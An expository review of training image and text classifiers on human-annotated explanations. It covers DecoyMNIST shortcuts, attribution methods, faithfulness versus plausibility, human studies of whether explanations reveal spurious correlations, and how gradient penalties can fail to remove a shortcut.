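# Training AI models on explanations when the explanations are unreliable

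## How training on explanations works and how explanations fail

Human-guided training is a group of machine learning methods in which people give a model the correct answers and also indicate what it should base its decisions on. Typically, a neural network classifies an image or a text, a second procedure estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, and a person marks the parts that should or should not have contributed. Training then changes the network so that this estimate, which serves as the explanation, agrees better with the person's marks. Researchers also call this explanation-guided learning or machine learning from explanations.

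Training on explanations is mainly used to stop models from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) mentions networks that used hospital tags in chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia, and networks that used bandages in photographs of skin lesions to diagnose cancer. Such a model can score well on images from the same source as its training data and fail on images from elsewhere. The method depends on computed explanations, which are often wrong or unstable.

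### A digit classifier with a shortcut

The standard test case is DecoyMNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They placed a 4×4-pixel gray square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square reveals the label, because the digit y always gets a shade of 255 − 25y. Every 3, for example, has a shade of 180. In the test images, the shade is random. A test on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label is a shifted test.

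On ordinary MNIST, their small network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. On DecoyMNIST, it reached 99.6% in training and 55% on the shifted test. In one error they show, the network labels a 7 as a 3 because of the square. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had learned to use the digits as well as the square. The size of the effect also varies with the network. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and got 78.9% on the shifted test, against 98.8% for the same network on data without squares.

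Adding correctly labelled images or fixing wrong labels would not solve this problem. On every training image, a rule based on the shade gives the same answer as a rule based on the digit, so a loss that only compares answers cannot distinguish the two rules. More images from the same source would have the same match between shade and digit, and correcting the existing labels would change only about four in every thousand.

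Ross and colleagues used a toy dataset of 5×5 colour images to show that marking irrelevant pixels can give a network information that the labels don't contain. In one class, the four corner pixels all match and the three top-middle pixels all differ; in the other class, neither is true. Either rule alone gives perfect accuracy. Their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training, but when they penalised reliance on the corners, it learned the top-middle rule from the same labels. This required marking the corners on about 1,000 examples, 5% of the dataset, or on only 50 if every training batch included marked examples.

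Images in which the square doesn't match the digit would also separate the two rules, but collecting them requires already knowing about the square, which explanations are supposed to reveal.

### The four-step loop

Explanatory interactive learning is a loop in which a model shows a prediction and its explanation, a person corrects both, and the model trains again. Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* as an extension of active learning, where a program picks unlabelled examples for a person to label. Friedrich and colleagues later divided the loop into four steps called Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

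Select means choosing an example to show. The choice can be random, manual or strategic, and a common strategy is to pick the examples the model is least certain about. This strategy can miss images where the model relies on a strong shortcut, because the model may be quite certain about them.

In the Explain step, the model predicts a label and an explanation method reports what the prediction depended on. The output is usually an attribution, which assigns an importance score to each part of the input, such as a pixel or word. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a husky that a model classifies as a wolf. The attribution highlights the snow in the background, because snow was common in the training pictures of wolves. A model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, so Teso and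 Kersting suggest showing none until after some initial rounds.

In the Obtain step, the person responds to the model's prediction and explanation. If both are right, no correction is needed. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts of the input that the model should not have used. Ordinary active learning does not handle this last case, which is the one that matters for DecoyMNIST. The marks are the human annotation, usually a mask of ones and zeros over the input. Researchers working on text call this annotation a rationale. Friedrich and colleagues note that people generally find it easier to name a wrong reason than to outline the right one, partly because the relevant region of an image is much smaller than the irrelevant rest.

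The Revise step uses the annotation to change the model, through either the training data or the loss. Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, changes the data. It copies the example a few times, puts random values in the marked part, keeps the label, and adds the copies to the training set. Snow then no longer reliably predicts the label. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) tested CAIPI on a version of DecoyMNIST with pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the shifted test rose from 48% to 82% with one altered copy per image and to 85% with three. The penalty of Ross and colleagues, which changes the loss, also reached 85%. The experiment used a simulated annotator that marked every square correctly, as is common in this literature, so results like these test the Revise step far more than the rest of the loop.

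In their one small study with people, seventeen undergraduates watched the same sequence of examples, predictions and labels three times. 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and 12% when the explanations never did. Since the predictions were identical, the explanations alone changed the students' minds. Someone who relies on explanations this way will correct whatever the explanation shows, whether or not the model works that way.

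### The explanation loss

Methods that change the loss share a general objective, which Friedrich and colleagues write in roughly this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\, M\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with adjustable weights $\theta$, $X$ the inputs and $y$ the correct labels. The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the output of the guided explanation method, meaning the method whose output training optimises, and $M$ is the human annotation. The explanation loss $L_{\text{exp}}$ grows as the explanation departs from the annotation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the prediction loss. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) points out that the explanation usually has to be differentiable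 too, because training follows derivatives.

Ross and colleagues gave the best-known version. It penalises input gradients, the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its inputs:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The index $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the input values of each example and $k$ over the classes. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the model's probability for that class. The input value $x_{nd}$ is value $d$ of example $n$, for instance one pixel. The input gradient is $g_{nd} = \partial S_n/\partial x_{nd}$, where $S_n$ is the sum of $\log p_{nk}$ over all classes. The human annotation $A_{nd}$ is 1 if that value should be irrelevant and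 0 if the person has no objection to the model using it. The last term is standard regularisation, which keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

The mask for a 784-pixel DecoyMNIST image has ones at the 16 pixels of the square and zeros at the other 768. For each of the 16, training computes how fast the log probabilities would change if the pixel became slightly lighter or darker, squares the result and adds it to the loss. This penalty is larger the more the network responds to small changes of shade in the square, and it is zero if the network ignores the square. With the penalty, accuracy on the shifted test returned to the level of the same network on ordinary MNIST.

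The method shrinks gradients only in irrelevant places, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. It penalises the marked pixels rather than deleting them, because human marks may be imprecise. Accuracy on held-back training data, the usual guide, could not be used to choose $\lambda_1$, since those data contain the same shortcut. The paper recommends raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal in size. An error of a factor of ten does little harm, but a far larger value outweighs the labels and leaves the model guessing.

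Other versions use a different explanation method or a different comparison. Some reward attention to the right region, whereas Ross and colleagues penalise attention to the wrong one. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) is a medical example. Experts draw boxes around the signs of disease, training keeps the strongest half of the model's heatmap, and the explanation loss penalises any part of that half outside the boxes.

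### Ways to compute an explanation

Input gradients are the simplest explanation method. A large derivative at a pixel means that a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used input gradients to draw saliency maps, images that show which pixels matter, for deep networks. The gradients are also fast to compute, which matters because training on explanations requires explaining every training example repeatedly. On DecoyMNIST, Ross and colleagues needed 0.000045 seconds per explanation with input gradients, compared with 1.54 seconds with LIME, described below.

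A derivative describes the model at a single point, and it misleads when the output has levelled off. Take a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, although the score would be 0 if the input were 0. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, add up the derivatives along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

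$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's output, $i$ is the input value in question, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the average derivative along the line is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

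Grad-CAM (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) uses the gradients at a convolutional network's last convolutional layer to map the image regions that matter for a given class. The map is blurry because that layer represents the image as a coarse grid.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It hides random combinations of words or image patches, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Two runs can disagree because the sampling is random. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the components that came up most often.

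Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing, and people often interpret these as importance scores. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and showed that such alternative weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic test they had designed.

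### Faithfulness, plausibility and fragility

Much of that dispute is about what makes an explanation good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often mixed up. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's decision depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in human-guided training means how well it agrees with their view of what should matter.

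DecoyMNIST provides an example of plausibility without faithfulness. Friedrich and colleagues computed explanations for a network trained without any correction, which lost 20 percentage points on the shifted test because it relied on the shortcut. On their sample image, input gradients and LIME both highlighted the corner with the square, but Grad-CAM left it blank. A person who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have no reason to object to the network's use of the corner, so the map is plausible in the way that matters here. It is also very probably unfaithful, since the other two methods highlighted the corner in the same image. One image is limited evidence, however, because the network may have relied on the digit in this case.

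People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation always loses something because it simplifies the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

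The explanation loss in the objective above therefore measures plausibility, because it compares an explanation with a human annotation. Minimising it makes explanations more plausible by construction, but no term in the formula rewards faithfulness.

Fragility is a separate defect: large changes in an explanation after changes to the input or the model that barely affect the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, define it for images. An explanation is fragile if somebody can produce a second image that looks the same and gets the same label, yet has a substantially different explanation. To find one, they search for a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that solves

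$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted label,}$$

where $I$ is the attribution, $D$ measures how much two attributions differ, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any single pixel may change. The cause lies in the shape of the function that a network computes. Many networks are close to piecewise linear, like a surface made of a great many flat facets. A tiny step across an edge barely changes the height of the surface but can turn the slope in a new direction, and gradient-based explanations report the slope.

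Whether a fragile explanation is also unfaithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. Ross and colleagues call input gradients necessarily faithful, and the gradients are faithful at each single point because they give the exact local slope. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs must have similar explanations, and a fragile method fails that standard. This wider standard is the relevant one for training, because a penalty that fixes the slope at the training images is of little use if the slope is different at the slightly different images the model processes later.

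### The assumption behind the training

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, making them match what experts know should bring the behaviour into line as well. Ghitu and colleagues observe that later methods assume the explanations are faithful, and Friedrich and colleagues openly acknowledge that their comparison does so. Dembinsky and colleagues focus on whether better agreement between explanations and annotations means that the model decides differently. The explanations also have to remain faithful throughout training. An explanation method might describe an ordinary network well but poorly describe one that has been trained for thousands of steps to produce the explanations people want.

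A correction can fail to reach the decision at several points:

- The explanation may hide the shortcut, so that nobody corrects it, or show a fault that the model does not have. In the second case, as Teso and colleagues warn, people spend their effort repairing an artefact of the explanation.
- Pixels and words may be the wrong units. If an attribution highlights a red sports car, it remains unclear whether the model responded to the car, to its being a sports car or to the colour.
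- The network may reduce the explanation loss by changing its explanations while its predictions go on depending on the shortcut.
- It may give up the marked shortcut and adopt another that nobody marked.
- Accuracy may improve for reasons that have nothing to do with what people marked. Ross and colleagues note that penalising the gradients of all inputs, with no human judgement involved, can improve performance on new data by itself.
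- If explanations are fragile, two nearly identical images can push the weights in different directions.
- The final check may be circular. A map from the guided explanation method will tend to look good after training, because training optimised that map. A sounder check uses a held-out explanation method, one that played no part in training, together with a shifted test.

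## Whether explanations show people the fault that needs correcting

A person in the training loop can correct only what the explanation shows. If a model relies on a hospital tag but its heatmap highlights the bones, the person will approve the explanation and the model will keep its shortcut. If the heatmap highlights something the model does not use, the person may mark it as irrelevant, and training will then penalise a region that might hold useful evidence. Accuracy scores seldom reveal the shortcut, because validation and test data often contain it too, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

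In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether explanations show people the fault. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis. The network relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, and the engineer has no reason to suspect the tag.

### Models with a planted shortcut

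The researchers planted an artefact in one class of the training images so that they would know the right answer in advance. The artefact was a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, which they class as visible, or a blurred background, which they class as non-visible. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis, or recognised ten breeds of dog. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

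They then confirmed from the networks' behaviour that the shortcut had taken hold. For an artefact $c$ planted in class $j$, the score of a model $f$ is

$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x \oplus c$ is the image $x$ with the artefact added. This is the probability that adding the artefact moves an image into class $j$ when the model had put it elsewhere. A model scoring above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut. A model scoring below 0.1 for every class and every artefact counted as sound.

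Three families of explanation went into the test:

- Attributions came from input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages input gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back through the network).
- TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images showing the concept, such as tagged X-rays, and a linear classifier learns to separate their internal activations from those of other images. The TCAV score reflects how the output for the class responds to a shift in that direction.
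- Influence functions rank the training images by their estimated effect on the model's loss for one test image. If the test image and all the top-ranked training images carry a tag, the tag is a suspect.

Adebayo and colleagues compared attributions using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their bone-age results. Each number is the similarity between a heatmap and an ideal map that marks only the artefact.

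| Bone-age model and image | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on tag, tagged image | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Relies on blur, blurred image | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Sound, tagged image | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps located the tag moderately well but missed the blur. Their format is probably part of the reason. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but blur is a quality of a whole region, so even a map that highlighted the background wouldn't show what was wrong with it. Heatmaps also affect what people look for. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants had to name the features a classifier was sensitive to. Those who saw heatmaps named a significantly larger share of features with a specific location in the image, such as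 fur patterns, and a smaller share of general attributes.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts that a radiologist would check, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for shortcut models and sound models did not differ significantly. Influence functions revealed the artefact only if the person picked a test image that contained it. A common check on their rankings of training images is the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image. This share went up when the model relied on a shortcut, so the check could wrongly reassure people.

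### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

These results distinguish between people who already suspect the tag and people who don't. Someone who suspects it can choose tagged images, request the explanation for the class that the tag might indicate, and see whether the tag stands out. Without that suspicion, a person has to come across the right image, look at the explanation for the right class and recognise the highlighted region as a problem.

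Adebayo and colleagues simulated the second situation by comparing heatmaps from shortcut models and sound models on images without the artefact. For the bone-age tag, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. They conclude that the heatmaps would not alert anybody, which is likely, but the numbers only weakly support it. On their own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ, and without a comparison between two sound models it is unclear how much of the difference was related to the tag. The simulation is also pessimistic for human-guided training, because the examples in explanatory interactive learning usually come from the same source as the training data, so a person would regularly see tagged images. Blur, however, would still be hard to notice no matter how many blurred images the person saw.

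A more promising approach is to give people a list of candidate shortcuts, so that they don't have to notice one unaided. Adebayo and colleagues tried an automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) used features that a network had already learned. Crowd workers saw a visualisation of one feature next to a description of one class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers covered the five most important features for each of 768 classes and flagged 468 of these 3,840 pairs as spurious.

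*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies a similar idea to sound. Its method cuts out the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions, captions them with audio-language models, and uses a language model to extract the recurring concepts, which a person then audits. The method reliably recovered shortcuts that the researchers had set up, such as a model using laughter to predict applause. Pooling many explanations helps because a pattern that looks accidental in one example is easier to recognise when it recurs.

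### False alarms on sound models

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, false alarms. The sound models did not use the tag, but their heatmaps on tagged images resembled a map of the tag almost as closely as the shortcut models' heatmaps did. In the dog-breed results, the similarity between input gradients and a tag-only map was higher for sound models (0.76) than for shortcut models (0.71), so someone judging by these heatmaps would have had slightly more reason to correct the sound model. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also gave the highest false-alarm scores, and randomisation checks suggest that its heatmaps depend little on the network's upper layers. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

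A false alarm about a tag mostly wastes the annotator's time, since a tag has no medical meaning. A false alarm does more harm if the highlighted region is informative, because the correction trains the model to ignore evidence it needs.

One safeguard is to test whether the model relies on the suspected cue before correcting anything. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers, using training examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. A model that relies on the cue will predict the associated label more often in these examples than when the cue is absent, and a one-sided statistical test determines whether the difference is large enough to pursue. The check needs examples in which cue and label disagree. For DecoyMNIST, one would have to make them by changing the shade of the square.

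### How people rated the models

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible shortcuts and the other did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
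|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the shortcut models from 4 to 3, the midpoint of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on heatmaps, says that participants did not fully reject the biased model, which is more precise than calling the explanations useless. With SmoothGrad, both groups rated the sound model a point higher than the shortcut model, so the heatmaps evidently gave people some information. But a vague doubt is of little use in human-guided training, because the annotator has to say which part of the input the model is wrongly relying on. A general rating does not measure whether people could do that.

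### A trained classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some explanations contain plenty of information about unknown shortcuts. They first criticised the similarity measures. On a simple shape-recognition task, they compared a heatmap of pure noise with an ideal heatmap that highlights the artefact whenever the model uses it. On the measure for known shortcuts, the ideal heatmap scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Such a small difference makes the measure hard to interpret, although this criticism does not affect the study with people.

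Their own test replaces the human reader with a machine learning classifier. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without one, and generated explanations from all of them. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a shortcut model. Its accuracy on the remaining 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 amounts to guessing. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, the lowest possible classification loss, in bits, is

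$$\ell^{*} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}\big(P_{\text{shortcut}},\, P_{\text{sound}}\big),$$

where $P_{\text{shortcut}}$ and $P_{\text{sound}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers fell short of this optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy.

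The scores were well above chance. Heatmaps from integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of synthetic shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on another. Influential training examples scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and extracted concepts between 0.57 and 0.74. On the second set of shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heatmaps of images that lacked the artefact and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would help a person.

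The two papers are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person would notice the fault, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanation contains any trace of it. Unlike any annotator, Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from thousands of explanations labelled as coming from shortcut or sound models. The same artefact also appeared in training and testing, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. The shortcut and sound models learned from different data, and the classifier may also have picked up other traces of that difference. Such a classifier might flag a model for inspection, but it would not show the annotator what to mark.

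### What people infer from an explanation

People also infer more from explanations than the explanations show. In Teso and Kersting's study of seventeen students, the task was to classify 3×3 black-and-white images, which were positive if both top corners were white. Each session had five rounds, and the predictions were wrong in the first three and right in the last two. The explanation highlighted two pixels. In one session it settled on the top corners from the fourth round, and in another it never did.

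The students' answers about both the learned rule and the system's accuracy followed the explanations. When they saw no explanations, eleven of the seventeen believed that the system had learned to classify correctly. Thirteen believed this when the explanations became right, and five when the explanations stayed wrong. Fourteen, twelve and seven students, respectively, wanted to check the system on ten more images. Teso and Kersting interpret these results as showing that explanations guide trust appropriately. That holds if the explanations are faithful, which the students could not check. If a model that relied on a shortcut produced convincing explanations, the same reaction would leave the shortcut in place. The group was small, and because every student saw all the sessions, contrast between sessions may have enlarged the differences.

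A study with clinicians shows the same risk in a more realistic task. According to Healthcare Dive, the clinicians judged how likely a patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, sometimes with advice from an AI model. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, a change that was not statistically significant.

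Explanations can mislead even when every detail in them is correct. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed the model to 83 people, along with varying amounts of correct but unhelpful information, such as its overall accuracy and profiles of similar candidates. They left out the importance scores that would have exposed the rule. People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Concerns about race or gender were most common among those who saw the least information (12 of 28), but nobody in the study fully worked out the rule.

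The order in which people see good and bad explanations seems to matter less. Earlier research suggested that people who first see a system do well rely on it too much, which would be a problem for a loop that shows one example after another. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 713 participants in total. People saw blurred photographs of faces with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when the errors appeared.

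In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% over the session for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The average overlap between people's boxes and the true location was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 respectively. The clearest effect of order was on difficult images, where people who saw many errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes (0.19) than the other two groups did (0.24). In the second experiment, participants believed the model had been updated between two sessions, and its performance in the first had no effect on how much they agreed with it in the second.

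Difficulty and wrong explanations had much larger effects. In the first experiment, overlap was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones, and 0.80 when the box was right compared with 0.69 when it was wrong. Annotators therefore did worse when the box needed correcting, although part of this gap arises because confirming a perfect box gives a perfect score and moving one by hand rarely does. The task also favoured the annotators, who knew what a face looks like and had been told what to look for. The study therefore shows that people can correct a visible fault when they know what kind of fault to expect, but it does not test whether they would notice one they did not suspect.

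### Withholding poor explanations

One option is to withhold poor explanations from people. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) add a second classifier to the model, called a rejector, that scores each explanation. If the score is below a threshold, the system shows neither the explanation nor the prediction and leaves the decision to a person.

The rejector, REX, learns from explanations labeled as high or low quality. Its inputs are the importance scores and two automatic measurements. One estimates faithfulness from how much the prediction changes when relevant or irrelevant features are altered. The other measures stability as the average correlation between explanations from ten runs of the explanation method. People can also flag individual scores as wrong. REX then makes extra training examples by slightly altering scores that should not affect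 the label, such as the unflagged scores of a poor explanation. The threshold sets how many cases go to people, so it can be adjusted to the time they have.

The researchers trained a model to use five features, including distance to goal and the goalkeeper's position, to estimate the probability that a football shot becomes a goal. To collect real judgments, they recruited 175 people who watch and play football to rate explanations for 1,050 shots, with five ratings per explanation. Explanations with an average rating below 3 out of 5 were classed as low quality. After the researchers removed careless raters and explanations that raters strongly disagreed on, 718 explanations remained.

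REX reached an AUROC of 0.64 on these data. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one, and guessing gives 0.5. The best alternative, a method trained only on human ratings, reached 0.53, and the model's own confidence reached 0.46. So the model's confidence does not predict whether people will accept an explanation, and REX does modestly better. REX might do worse on the disputed explanations that the researchers removed.

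What the ratings measure matters more for training than how well REX predicts them. Raters judged how closely each explanation matched the way they would explain the prediction themselves, so the ratings measure plausibility. If the model reasons roughly as people do, an implausible explanation is probably also unfaithful, and the ratings will tend to favour faithful explanations. But if the model relies on a shortcut, as on DecoyMNIST, raters would mark down the heatmaps that correctly highlight the gray square.

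In the researchers' simulated experiments, where REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99, an explanation counted as high quality only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. For a model that predicts income from census data, the list of features that should not matter included sex, race and native country. An explanation that truthfully reported the model's use of sex and race therefore counted as low quality. Withholding that prediction is sensible when the model is in use, because a person should decide the case. During training, however, the same rule would hide the explanation that most needs a correction. A rejector for human-guided training would have to discard unfaithful or unstable explanations and send the faithful but implausible ones to the annotator first.

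## How a model can satisfy the explanation loss and keep its shortcut

Even when a person marks the shortcut correctly, the model may keep using it. An explanation covers only part of how a network reaches its answer, so training may find weights that improve the explanation but barely change the predictions. Training on the labels encourages this, because the shortcut still predicts them.

### A constructed example

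An invented model with a single shortcut makes the problem concrete. Let $s$ be 1 if an X-ray carries a hospital tag and 0 if it does not, and let the model's output for pneumonia depend on the tag through

$$g(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3, \qquad g'(s) = 6s(1-s).$$

Every training image has $s=0$ or $s=1$. The gradient is $6\cdot 0\cdot 1 = 0$ without the tag and $6\cdot 1\cdot 0 = 0$ with it. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is therefore zero on every training image, and raising its weight $\lambda_1$ has no effect. Yet $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=3-2=1$, so adding the tag moves the output from 0 to 1. The output changes between these two values of $s$, where there are no training images, and the slope peaks at 1.5 when $s=0.5$.

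Integrated gradients detect the dependence. With a baseline of $s'=0$, a tagged image gets the attribution

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \big[3\alpha^2-2\alpha^3\big]_0^1 = 1,$$

which is the full change in output. A rough calculation is enough: averaging the gradient at just four points (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8) gives 1.03. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* turns this into a general requirement called sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Integrated gradients always meet this requirement, and input gradients do not. The drawback is cost, since integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation.

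A levelled-off output can mislead input gradients in an ordinary network too, but only by accident. An explanation loss favours such flat spots because it pushes the slope towards zero at the training images and does not constrain it between them. In DecoyMNIST, the square has ten shades in training, 25 steps apart, so a network could in principle respond to it like a staircase, flat at each shade and steep in between.

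Smoothness limits how much the output can change between the two ends. Suppose the slope of the output cannot change by more than $K$ per unit of $s$. The slope is zero at both ends, so at any point in between it is at most the smaller of $Ks$ and $K(1-s)$. Plotted against $s$, this bound forms a triangle of area $K/4$, so switching the tag can change the output by at most $K/4$. For the invented model, $K$ is 6, which leaves enough room for a change of 1. If $K$ were 0.4, switching the tag could change the output by at most 0.1.

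### The same flaw in a trained network

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues found this behaviour in a very small, three-layer network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. The network was meant to use the horizontal coordinate and ignore the vertical one. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was close to vertical at all the training points, as the penalty requires, but it curved elsewhere, so the prediction still depended on the vertical coordinate. Strong regularisation of the weights straightened the boundary.

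They also proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a method that fits smooth random functions to data. Their fitted function has a derivative of exactly zero in the shortcut direction at every training point. When the shortcut changes by $\delta$, the output still changes by at least an amount proportional to

$$\delta\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

times a factor that depends on the input. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the functions tend to vary, and a small ratio $\alpha/\beta$ means very smooth functions. A gradient penalty therefore removes the shortcut everywhere only if the model is very smooth to begin with. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but it agrees with the experiment.

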